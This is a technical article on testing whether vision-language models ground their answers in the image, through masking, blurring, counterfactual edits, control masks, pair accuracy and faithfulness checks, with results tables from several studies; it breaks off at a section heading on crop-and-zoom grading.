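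To check whether FPVG reflects what a model used, Reich and colleagues ranked the objects in each image by their importance to UpDn. They used attention, Grad-CAM, and leave-one-out, which removes one object at a time and records how far the answer's score falls. For a question with five relevant objects, they counted how many ranked in the top five. They did the same for the irrelevant objects.

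| Ranking | Relevant objects at the top: passed FPVG | Relevant objects at the top: failed FPVG | Irrelevant objects at the top: passed FPVG | Irrelevant objects at the top: failed FPVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 60.9% | 26.6% | 16.7% | 51.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 10.4% | 8.5% | 53.7% | 67.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 29.8% | 16.0% | 52.0% | 71.7% |

With all three rankings, relevant objects ranked higher on questions that passed FPVG, and irrelevant ones ranked lower. Leave-one-out gives limited support for FPVG because both are removal tests, so they should agree to some extent whatever the model does. The support from Grad-CAM is also weak, with a difference of only 2 points for the relevant objects. Attention gives the best support because it doesn't involve removing anything, although researchers disagree about how well it shows what caused an answer.

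### Blacking out objects in photographs

Since current VLMs take a grid of patches, evaluators usually hide evidence by painting over the pixels. Lan and colleagues did this with seven open-weight models on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. They used up to 149 questions whose correct answer was "yes". GPT-5 picked out the object named in the question, a detector drew a box around it, and a segmentation model traced its outline. The "black mask" covers only the object's own pixels, while the "black box" covers the whole bounding box. They also ran both versions on MME, a broader benchmark. The table shows how often each model said "yes":

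| Model | POPE, original | POPE, black mask | POPE, black box | MME, original | MME, black mask | MME, black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
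| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

Blacking out the object lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's "yes" rate on POPE only from 0.99 to 0.94, and the black box lowered it to 0.84. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models' reliance on vision is shallow, but this is the most stable row in the table. The black box halved Qwen3-VL-4B's rate on POPE and roughly halved Qwen3-VL-8B's on MME.

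Qwen3-VL-8B must have kept saying "yes" after the object disappeared mostly because of the rest of the photograph, since the language prior doesn't explain the unchanged answers. When Lan and colleagues replaced the whole photograph with a black picture and allowed "unknown" as an answer, five of the seven models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, never said "yes" to these questions, and a sixth did so once.

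Lan and colleagues also measured the decision margin, which shows how strongly a model prefers "yes" at the first token of its answer:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

They give these averages for one model, which they don't name:

| Image | Mean margin | Equivalent odds on "yes" | Mean probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.56 | 96 to 1 | 93% |
| Black mask | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 77% |
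| Black box | 1.14 | 3 to 1 | 61% |
| Black picture | −0.14 | About even | 47% |

The black mask lowered the margin on 86% of the questions, and by more than 1 on 62%. So the object's pixels seem to have supported the answer in most cases, even when hiding them didn't change it. Lan and colleagues didn't paint a patch of the same size elsewhere in the photograph, so the size of that support is uncertain, and some of the drop may be a reaction to the black paint.

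### The Visual Insensitivity Gap

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the evidence and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) for an image $x$ and a question $q$ is

$$\text{VSI} = \text{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x, q) \,\|\, f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\big) = \sum_t f(t \mid x, q)\, \log \frac{f(t \mid x, q)}{f(t \mid x_\sigma, q)}$$

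where $f(t \mid x, q)$ is the probability that the next token is $t$, and $x_\sigma$ is the image with the relevant region blurred. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the blur changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Zhang counts a sample as insensitive if its VSI is below 0.05. For a model choosing only between "yes" and "no", a fall in "yes" from 95% to 90% gives a VSI of 0.017, and a fall from 95% to 85% gives 0.051, just above the threshold.

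A detector uses the main noun phrase in the question to find the region. Across six models and three benchmarks (POPE, MMVP and HallusionBench), between 40% and 97% of the samples were insensitive to masking that region.

The models did make some use of the image. When Zhang tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 200 samples, 41.5% were insensitive to blurring the region, but only 6% were insensitive to blurring the whole image.

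Zhang then tested whether the vision encoder's output reflected the blur. For each model, he trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell blurred images from clean ones using that output. On 83 insensitive samples, the probes were right 72–79% of the time, while the model's most likely token changed on only 2–11%. He concludes that the information reaches the encoder but not the answer, and argues that the probe results rule out the blur being too weak.

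The probe can't rule that out, because it detects the blur and not the loss of the evidence. If the encoder registers a chair's soft edges but still represents a chair, the model should keep saying that there is one. A better probe would try to read the answer from the encoder's output, such as whether there is a chair or whether the glove is brown or black. If it could still do so after the blur, the evidence was still there.

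The size of the gap is also misleading. Zhang subtracts the share of changed tokens from the probe's accuracy, which gives a gap of 66–71 points. But a probe that had learned nothing would be right half the time, so even an undetectable blur would produce a gap of about 50 points if no tokens changed.

Another problem is that about half of POPE's questions are about objects that aren't in the photograph, so the correct answer is "no". The detector still returned a box for more than 97% of the POPE samples. If Zhang's sample had the usual even split, many of those boxes must have been around something else, and blurring that shouldn't change a correct "no". On average, 42% of the POPE samples were insensitive, and such questions could account for a good part of that.

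Some of the insensitivity may come from faulty output. Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated a single meaningless token on 333 of the 500 POPE questions. Zhang left these replies out of the accuracy figures but kept the samples in the VSI figures, where a model that keeps repeating one token could look insensitive to the image.

Zhang also found that different models tended to be insensitive on the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. He attributes this to how the models' vision encoders were trained. Misplaced boxes and blurs that leave the answer visible would produce the same pattern, because every model received the same altered images.

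### What an unchanged answer can mean

If the answer stays the same after masking, the model could produce it without the hidden pixels. It may still have used them when they were visible.

The mask may leave a silhouette, and a black glove shape at the end of a fielder's arm is fairly good evidence of a glove. The black box hides the outline, which may be why it lowered every model's "yes" rate further than the black mask did. But the box also hides some of the background, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outline. An evaluator could test that effect separately by painting a black glove shape over a player's bare hand.

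The context may also be a good reason for the answer. Fielders nearly always wear gloves, so a person who saw the blacked-out photograph would probably say there was a glove. Lan and colleagues treat a lower "yes" rate as better throughout, but on a question like this, switching to "no" would be bad reasoning. A question about the glove's colour would be different, because the grass and the uniform don't reveal it.

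An evaluator can find out how much a mask should matter by showing the same masked images to people. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) did this for scene descriptions. It covered about a third of each of 200 images with a soft-edged black window, in three different positions, and collected descriptions from 60 online workers and from the models. For VQA, the evaluator would ask people the question instead of collecting descriptions. If most of them still answer "yes", a model that does the same has not failed.

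The answer can also stay the same if the evidence appears twice in the image, as an invoice total sometimes does, and the evaluator hides only one copy.

Even if no trace of the evidence remains, a model that had read the colour from the glove may still answer "brown" from its prior. This may be detectable in the probabilities, since the model should be less confident once the glove is masked.

### Where masking changes many answers

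POPE's questions make it easy for a model to do without the evidence, because the rest of a scene often suggests which objects are in it. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, used questions about details in high-resolution images that the surroundings are less likely to give away. They tested Qwen3.5-4B, which reasons at length before it answers, on 524 multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, V\* and TreeBench. They masked either the evidence or a region of equal area elsewhere:

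| Share of the image that the evidence covers | Questions | Accuracy, evidence hidden | Accuracy, equal area hidden elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.21% | 174 | 42.5% | 70.1% |
| 0.21–2.4% | 175 | 37.1% | 62.3% |
| Above 2.4% | 175 | 31.4% | 45.1% |
| All | 524 | 37.0% | 59.2% |

Hiding the evidence lowered accuracy by 22 points more than hiding an equal area elsewhere, which lowered it by only about 1 point. The model also wrote much longer reasoning without the evidence (9,251 tokens on average, compared with 5,784), as one might expect if it was searching for what was missing. The 37% of questions it still answered correctly include lucky guesses among the options.

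The effect was largest for the smallest regions, though this may partly reflect a difference between the benchmarks. Each V\* question is about one small object, and masking it lowered the score by 39 points more than the control did. TreeBench questions are about how several objects relate, and the difference there was 13 points.

These results are consistent with those on POPE. A model can rely heavily on context when asked whether a chair is present and still need to see a distant kite to name its colour. A masking result from one kind of question is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles another.

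Wang and colleagues also tested the evidence by itself. They let the encoder process the whole image, then passed on only the visual tokens inside the evidence box. Accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 60.1% for all the tokens and 38.0% for an equal area of other tokens. The evidence was sufficient on average, unlike in Layered-VQA, where models did much worse with only the minimal layers. One reason may be that the tokens kept their original positions and the encoder had already added information to them from the surrounding image.

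That exchange makes it harder to remove evidence by deleting tokens after encoding. Lan and colleagues randomly deleted 75% of the visual tokens at that stage, and the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE fell by only about 3%. Painting three-quarters of the photograph black before encoding lowered each model's accuracy by 18 points. Random deletion also leaves a few tokens from most large objects, so mixing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, an evaluator who wants to remove the glove should do so before encoding the image.

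### When the mask itself changes the answer

A photograph with a black rectangle in it is unlike most of the images a model saw in training, and the model may get a question wrong for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. They then trained the same kind of network from scratch on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.5%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

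Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore retrains the network on masked images before measuring how much accuracy falls. Retraining a large VLM for each kind of mask would take a lot of compute, and as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained model is not the one the evaluator wanted to study. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR is also biased towards blurry heatmaps.

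In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of ordinary photographs and examined the wrong answers that resulted. As they removed more patches, a convolutional network increasingly answered "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least important patches first. They also compared four rankings of patch importance, one of them random, by removing the top patches in each and measuring how often the prediction changed. All four did about equally well on this network, so a masking test would have seemed to confirm any region as the evidence.

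The problem largely disappeared when they used a vision transformer and deleted the patches from its input without replacing them. Most current VLMs use a vision transformer as their encoder, so an evaluator may be able to do this when the weights are open. With a closed model, the evaluator can only change the pixels.

How much a mask disturbs a VLM seems to depend on the model and the images. Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Vanishes*, a different team from the one behind the POPE experiments, tested versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 300 questions about images from robotic surgery. They masked the surgical instruments or a random area of the same size:

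| Version of the model | Original image | Random area hidden | Instruments hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.0% | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| Trained on correct answers | 61.0% | 45.7% | 33.7% |
| Trained to imitate a larger model | 72.7% | 51.3% | 36.7% |

Hiding the instruments lowered the third version's score by 36 points, but hiding a random area lowered it by 21, so only about 15 points of the drop were specific to the instruments. The random area may sometimes have covered something relevant. But neither mask affected the version without further training, so training on these images seems to have made the model sensitive to masks in general. On their retinal scans, by contrast, random masks made little difference to most of the trained models.

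### Controls

The most important control is a second mask of the same size and shape, placed away from the evidence. The result to report is the difference between the two:

$$\text{evidence-specific effect} = \text{Acc}_{\text{control hidden}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{evidence hidden}}$$

For Qwen3.5-4B, this is the 22 points in Wang and colleagues' test. The control mask should cover something about as noticeable as the evidence, such as another player's cap, because hiding a patch of grass may disturb the model less. Trying several random placements of the control mask per question is better than using one. If the evidence fills most of the picture, there is no room for a control mask, so the evaluator has to leave the question out. Wang and colleagues dropped 72 of TreeBench's 405 questions because the boxes marking the evidence didn't allow a control mask of equal area.

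The evaluator should also try several fills, such as grey, noise and blur. Jain and colleagues used eight fill colours to find the patches that mattered most to their convolutional network, and the results agreed with one another hardly better than random choices would have. Black is an especially bad fill for the glove question, because a model that answers "black" may simply be giving the colour of the fill.

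A fill that the model met in training can exaggerate its dependence on the evidence. Lan, Ma and colleagues trained one version of their model to lose confidence when black paint covered the relevant part of a retinal scan. To measure the effect, they used the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one:

$$m = \log p(\text{correct}) - \max_{\text{wrong}} \log p(\text{wrong})$$

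Masking the evidence with black lowered this margin by 2.02 more than masking a random area did. Filling both areas by inpainting instead reduced the difference to 1.20. For a version of the model that had never trained on masked images, the difference was nearly the same with black (0.79) as with inpainting (0.78).

Inpainting fills the hole with something that matches its surroundings, which avoids the black rectangle and, if it works well, the silhouette. Lan, Ma and colleagues used Telea inpainting, which spreads the surrounding colours inwards. An image generator gives more natural results but may paint in a new glove, so a person needs to check the pictures. If the glove disappears completely, the question no longer makes sense, and the best reply is that the fielder isn't wearing one.

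The size of the mask matters too. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) warns that overly destructive changes may make an image uninformative and so unfamiliar that the model fails. One precaution is to hide the evidence gradually. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) tests five levels, from no mask to a grey rectangle that covers the whole evidence box. The sides of the rectangle grow with the square root of the level, so the hidden area grows evenly. If accuracy collapses while most of the glove is still visible, the mask itself is probably the cause.

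Removing the whole image shows the model's default answer. If that matches its original answer, hiding the evidence is unlikely to change the answer, and only the probabilities can show an effect. But removing the whole image is no substitute for masking only the evidence. *VAUQ* (2026), which uses the effect of masking to estimate how far to trust a model's answers, got better results from masking the annotated evidence than from using a blank image.

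If a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning has usually determined the final answer by the time the model gives it, so the answer's probability may be close to 1 with or without the evidence. The evaluator can instead run the model on each version of the image, say, 20 times and count how often it answers "brown". This also works for closed models whose probabilities aren't available.

The repeated runs on the original image are another control. Wang and colleagues found that two runs of the same model on the same 1,396 questions differed by about 15 correct answers. More individual answers than that probably changed, since gains and losses cancel out. A test such as FPVG, which looks for changed answers, will count some of this random variation as an effect of the mask unless the evaluator subtracts it.

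Finally, the prompt should allow the model to say that it can't tell. That is the right answer when the model is asked the colour of a hidden glove, and a model limited to a list of colours has to guess. But some models seldom use the option. When Lan and colleagues added "unknown" to the possible answers on POPE and showed a completely black picture, InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time and the other six models never did. Under heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81% of the time, while Qwen3-VL-8B still never did. The evaluator should count "can't tell" separately from a switch to another colour, because a model that rarely answers "can't tell" may guess "brown" again even when the evidence it had used is hidden.

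## Editing the image so that the right answer changes

An evaluator can recolour the fielder's glove black and ask again what colour it is. A model that bases its answer on the glove now has to answer "black". The edited photograph still looks ordinary, whereas hiding the glove makes the photograph look odd and leaves the question with no good answer.

The result is easier to interpret when the glove is recoloured than when it is masked. If the model's answer changes from "brown" to "red" when a mask covers the glove, the mask may just have disrupted the model. If the answer changes from "brown" to "black" when the glove is recoloured black, the model very probably used the glove's colour, because disruption would seldom produce the right answer. If the two photographs differ only in the glove, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the change to the glove's pixels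 must have caused the change in answer.

An unchanged answer is also easier to judge when the edit changes the object instead of hiding it. "Brown" can be a sensible guess if the glove is hidden, but it is wrong if the edited image plainly shows a black glove.

### Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

*Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) tests models with two kinds of edit. A covariant edit changes the fact the question asks about, so the right answer changes too. An invariant edit changes something else, so the answer should stay the same. Both kinds use a neural network to remove an object from a photograph and fill in the background. The invariant edits remove objects that neither the question nor the answer mentions. The covariant edits remove one of the objects being counted in a counting question, so a model that had answered $n$ should now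 answer $n - 1$.

Three models from that period changed 7–18% of their answers after the invariant edits, which should have left the answers the same. The covariant edits should have lowered each answer by one, but the models' answers did not fall by that amount in 78–81% of cases.

The second result sounds worse than it is, because it compares each new answer with the model's own earlier answer. If a model miscounts three dogs as two and then correctly answers "two" after one dog is removed, its answer is marked inconsistent. The models went from wrong to right on 21–25% of the edited questions and from right to wrong on 29–32%. Comparing both answers with reference answers would be a better test.

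The invariant edits turned a wrong answer into a right one on about 3–7% of questions. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this would happen only about 0.01% of the time unless the model had been using the removed object. But their calculation assumes that a model disturbed by an edit picks at random from 3,000 possible answers. A model that scores "brown" and "black" almost equally could switch to the right one after a small change anywhere in the picture. An answer that changes after an invariant edit is therefore evidence of instability, but only weak evidence that the model relied on the removed object.

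Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, made both kinds of edit for newer models and matched them in size. The table shows how often each model changed its answer:

| Model | Edit that should change the answer | Edit that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 40% |
| GLM-4.6V | 77% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 20% |
| Grok 4.3 | 76% | 25% |

GPT-5-mini has the second-best result in the first column, but it changed 40% of its answers when the evidence stayed the same. An evaluator who saw only the first column would mistake some of that instability for grounding.

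### From one photograph to a scored pair

1. Choose a fact that decides the answer and could be different without anything else having to change. The colour of the glove works well. The total on an invoice is harder, because changing it alone makes the sums wrong, and a model that adds up the items has a good reason to give the old total.
2. Edit that fact. Make a control edit of similar size as well, such as recolouring the fielder's cap.
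3. Check both edits. Someone who hasn't seen the original should answer the question from the edited image, and someone else should compare the two images for unintended differences. A second model, from a different family than the models under test, can do a first pass. A person should still decide, because the second model may miss the same things.
4. Ask the same question about each image, in separate conversations.
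5. Count the pair as correct only if both answers match their own reference answers.

One edit can serve both purposes if the evaluator asks two questions about the edited image. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 64 photographs with two suitable objects in each. It recoloured each object in turn, then asked one question about the recoloured object and a control question about the other. The edit changed the hue of the selected pixels but not their saturation or brightness, which preserved shading and texture. The same method would turn a brown glove dark blue, but making it black would also require lowering the brightness.

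It makes sense to start the third step with the edits that changed a model's answer, since a faulty edit there counts against the model. Agarwal and colleagues had three people check 4,960 such edits, all of them invariant, meaning that the right answer was supposed to stay the same. All three people agreed that the original answer still held for 91% of the edits, so faulty edits may have caused up to about 9% of the changed answers.

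Showing the original and edited images in separate conversations matters because a model may stick to its first answer. When Zhu and colleagues showed the edited image second in the same conversation, the share of pairs that Qwen3.6-Plus got right fell from 80.2% to 49.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share hardly changed, going from 77.1% to 76.6%.

### Pair accuracy

*WorldFact-Bench* (2026) gives the usual formula. For pair $i$, $r_i$ is 1 if the answer for the original image is right and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ is the same for the edited image. Over $N$ pairs, the accuracy on the originals $R$, the accuracy on the edited images $F$ and the pair accuracy $P$ are

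$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i, \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i f_i, \qquad P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i f_i$$

Suppose the right answer is "yes" for one image in each pair and "no" for the other. A model that always says "yes" gets 50% of the images right but 0% of the pairs. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) proves this for any model that ignores the image and has no randomness in its output, since it gives the same answer for both images and no answer is right for both. A model that picks "yes" or "no" at random each time gets 25% of the pairs on average.

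As with answers and regions, accuracy on the originals and accuracy on the edited images don't determine pair accuracy. A model that is right on 80% of the originals and 80% of the edited images can have a pair accuracy anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of its errors fall in the same pairs.

A failed pair can mean that the model didn't respond to the edit, or that it responded but got the new answer wrong. To separate these, Zhu and colleagues calculate a collapse rate:

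$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{pairs with the same answer to both images and one of them right}}{\text{pairs with at least one right answer}}$$

They tested 24 models on 687 pairs, mostly diagrams and visual puzzles. Their published rates are enough to work out how the pairs divided for each model:

| Model | Images right | Both right | One right, same answer twice | One right, answers differ | Neither right |
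|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 79% | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 45% | 22% | 13% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55% | 42% | 2% | 24% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49% | 25% | 38% | 11% | 26% |

Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-32B got a similar share of the images right, but they failed in different ways. Qwen3-VL-32B often repeated its answer after the edit. Kimi K2.6 almost never did, so its problem seems to be misreading the image rather than ignoring it. (An empty reply never counts as a repeat, so a model that often runs out of space before answering would get a lower collapse rate than it deserves.)

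Zhu and colleagues found that repeated answers became less common as they changed more of the relevant elements. In some cases, then, a model that repeated its answer may have used the right part of the image but missed a small difference, rather than relied on its prior.

### Replacing the object in the question

In the experiments on POPE described earlier, Lan and colleagues also tried an entity swap. Gemini 3 replaced the object named in the question with something unrelated. The question stayed the same ("Is there a baseball glove in the image?"), so the right answer changed from "yes" to "no". The table shows how often six of the models still said "yes", next to their rates when a black box covered the object:

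| Model | Object under a black box | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.44 | 0.27 |

Lan and colleagues emphasise that all the rates are well above the ideal of zero, but the comparison with the black box is at least as informative. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers hardly seemed to depend on the evidence when a box hid the object, yet it answered "yes" only 34% of the time when something else was visible there. Much of this apparent insensitivity was probably a reasonable inference that the object was behind the box.

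Zero is the right target only if every swap worked. If the photograph had a second chair, or Gemini 3 left part of the original, "yes" would still be correct. Asking people the same questions about the edited photographs would give a fairer target. With at most 149 questions, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the differences among the three models scoring between 0.34 and 0.37 could be due to chance.

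The swap also has no control edit, so a model that becomes more likely to say "no" whenever a picture looks strange would do well on it. A control edit could expose this by replacing a different object in the same photograph and checking that the model still says "yes" to the original question.

### Editing what the model cites

The edits so far change what people consider to be the evidence. Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing, the method that Ding and colleagues used, changes what the model says its evidence was. It therefore tests whether the explanation is faithful, even if the model relied on the wrong thing:

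1. The model answers a question and then explains which visual feature led to the answer.
2. A language model extracts the features that the explanation cites and writes an editing instruction for each.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction.
4. The model answers and explains again. A language model acting as judge gives 1 or 0 for whether the new answer fits the edit, and 1 or 0 for whether the new explanation acknowledges it.

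The final score for each edit is the product of the two, so the answer and the explanation must both pass. These are the averages over 120 examples from OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge as well as the image:

| Model | Answer fits the edit | Explanation acknowledges it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
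| InternVL3-14B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

On this measure, even the best model failed about a third of the tests. But the edited images have no reference answers, so the judge has to decide what the edit should have changed, which is often debatable. One example in the prompt used to generate the edit instructions replaces the stethoscope around the neck of a man in a white coat with headphones. "Doctor" is still a fair answer for the edited image, even if the model truthfully reported noticing the stethoscope in the original.

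The judge's prompt uses the editing instruction to describe the edit, so if the editor failed to carry it out, a model that correctly described the unchanged picture would lose marks. When Ding and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B as both judge and instruction writer, the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.67 to 0.56. They recommend using the stronger language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have scored a model from its own family too generously, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because it changed the judge and the instruction writer at the same time.

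An evaluator could improve the test by having people write the expected answer for each edited image, and by also editing things left out of the explanation. If those edits change the answer just as often, the explanation has not identified what the answer depends on.

### Familiar objects with unfamiliar features

Editing a familiar object makes the image contradict what a model expects to see. *Vision Language Models are Biased*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row to chessboards, among other edits. Five leading models of 2025 were 100% accurate on the unaltered versions. On the altered images, they averaged 17% and gave the usual answer 76% of the time. That 17% includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51%, about what guessing would give. Without those questions,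 the average is 11%.

Counting the legs of the altered animals was among the hardest tasks, with 2% accuracy. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the output of VLMs' vision encoders, and it was right on 95% of the leg-counting images. This suggests that the extra leg was encoded in that output but did not affect the VLMs' answers. However, the five leading models are closed, so the classifier must have used encoders from other models.

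Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, ran a similar test with newer models and 554 pairs of images. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the original images to 49.5% on the altered ones. People who saw each image for only a few seconds scored 98.9% on the originals and 97.5% on the altered images. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the originals (96.9%) but scored 47.5% on the altered images, behind the open-weight Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. The researchers turned reasoning off for these runs. Turning it on for four of the open-weight models raised their accuracy on the altered images by about 4 points.

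Both papers record whether a wrong answer matches the usual count, which pair accuracy alone does not show. In *CounterCount*, 77% of the errors on altered images matched the usual count. If the models had simply been bad at counting, their errors would have been more varied.

Whether an edit adds or removes parts also matters. Models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when an edit removed a part, such as one of a dog's legs, and 22–36% of the time when it added parts. A test made up mostly of removals will therefore make a model look more dependent on its prior.

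The models apparently recognise the object from the picture and then answer with its usual count. The question's wording doesn't seem to trigger this prior, since accuracy hardly changed when Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal". Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4 points, and in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, removing the background raised it by 21. A blind test with "How many legs does this animal have?" would not reveal the models' reliance on the usual count, because the question doesn't name the animal.

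### When the model reports the edit regardless of the question

A model can also rely too much on the image. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested five small open-weight models on images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. The models named the visible colour nearly as accurately as in ordinary images, losing at most 7 points. But when they were asked what colour a strawberry usually is, their accuracy fell from 92–96% with an ordinary strawberry to 18–56% with a recoloured one. Most of the models usually gave the colour in the picture instead.

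If a model answers "black" after the evaluator recolours a baseball glove black, its answer may depend on the visible colour and very little on the question, which weakens the evidence from the edit. The evaluator can check by asking "What colour is a baseball glove usually?" about the edited photograph. The answer should still be "brown".

It also shows that models don't always answer from the prior. They report an unusual colour but miss a fifth leg, perhaps because the colour covers the whole object while the leg is a small detail on an otherwise normal-looking animal. Removing colour has a different effect from replacing it. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) converted pictures of 708 kinds of object to greyscale and asked three VLMs for the visible colour. They gave the expected answer, "gray", only 15–23% of the time. Some of their other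 answers may have been fair, since a swan still looks white in greyscale. But *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) also found that VLMs sometimes name an object's usual colour when the picture contains no colour, which its human participants never did.

An evaluator who only turns gloves bright blue may therefore overestimate how well a model identifies colours. The test should include greys and other colours that stand out less.

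### Traces, odd scenes and failed edits

An image generator may smooth the texture around an edit or shift the lighting, and a model could use these traces as a cue that the usual answer is wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) passes the unedited photograph through the same generator, so both images contain its traces. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem in 515 of their 687 pairs by drawing both images with a program, which also calculated the new answer. They used a generator for the other 172 and checked the results by hand.

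Generators may also alter things that the evaluator wanted to keep. Agarwal and colleagues removed only objects that filled less than 10% of the picture and, for counting questions, didn't overlap any other object to be counted. The evaluator can cut the recoloured glove out of the generated picture and paste it into the original, so that every other pixel stays the same. This won't fix a shadow or reflection that no longer matches, so someone still has to look at the result.

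A model's errors on implausible scenes may not carry over to ordinary ones. It might miscount the legs of a five-legged dog but correctly count the dogs in an ordinary photograph. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) strengthened the conflict between the image and the model's prior knowledge by mentioning the usual fact in the prompt before asking the question. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the edited ones, and nearly all its errors matched the usual fact. Sun and colleagues describe this as a stress test rather than a description of how models behave in normal use.

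Other designs stay closer to normal use. Agarwal and colleagues' counting edits leave an ordinary photograph with, for example, one dog fewer, and most of Zhu and colleagues' diagrams have no usual answer. Ding and colleagues' prompt asks for physically possible changes, although one of its examples makes two changes at once, turning a male firefighter into a woman and the hose into a cello. Lan and colleagues' swaps are less natural because they deliberately add an object that doesn't belong in the scene. For the glove question, the evaluator could compare a black glove with a blue one, since both are plausible. A model that always answers "brown" would get both wrong.

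Image generators often fail on the small details that decide an answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, when asked for an Audi with five rings, often drew the usual four. The team reviewed all the images by hand, kept usable pictures of 91 out of 100 animals, and drew the flags, boards and grids with code. Alzahrani and colleagues regenerated failed pairs until they passed a manual check. Ding and colleagues tried two editors and got similar average scores, but that doesn't show whether the individual edits worked.

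Discarding failed edits can make the test easier, because the remaining edits tend to be large and obvious. It may also favour or penalise models related to the generator, as Zhu and colleagues warn about their own benchmark. The evaluator should therefore report how many edits failed for each type of question. For text and numbers, changing the source document and rendering it again is safer than using a generator to repaint a digit.

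## Grading models that crop and zoom while they reason

A VLM often receives a large photograph at reduced size, because it can handle only a limited number of visual tokens. A glove on the far side of the field may shrink to a few blurred pixels. Some models get round this with a tool that crops and enlarges part of the image:

1. The model reads the question, writes some reasoning and requests a crop by giving the corners of a box.
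2. A program outside the model cuts that region out of the original image, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation as a new image.
3. The model continues with both the whole image and the crop available. It can request another crop or answer.
4. The run ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of calls.

OpenAI's o3 popularised cropping and zooming during reasoning in 2025, under the name "thinking with images". Most models that do this call a ready-made crop tool, but a few, such as Thyme and CodeV, write Python code to crop the image.

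The trace (the record of the model's reasoning, requests and crops) shows where the model looked. It is better evidence than a box drawn after the answer, because the model received those pixels before it answered. But the model can still ignore the crop and answer from its prior or from the whole image, which stays available throughout. The evaluator must therefore check that the crop contained the evidence and that its content affected the answer.

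### Whether the crop contained the evidence

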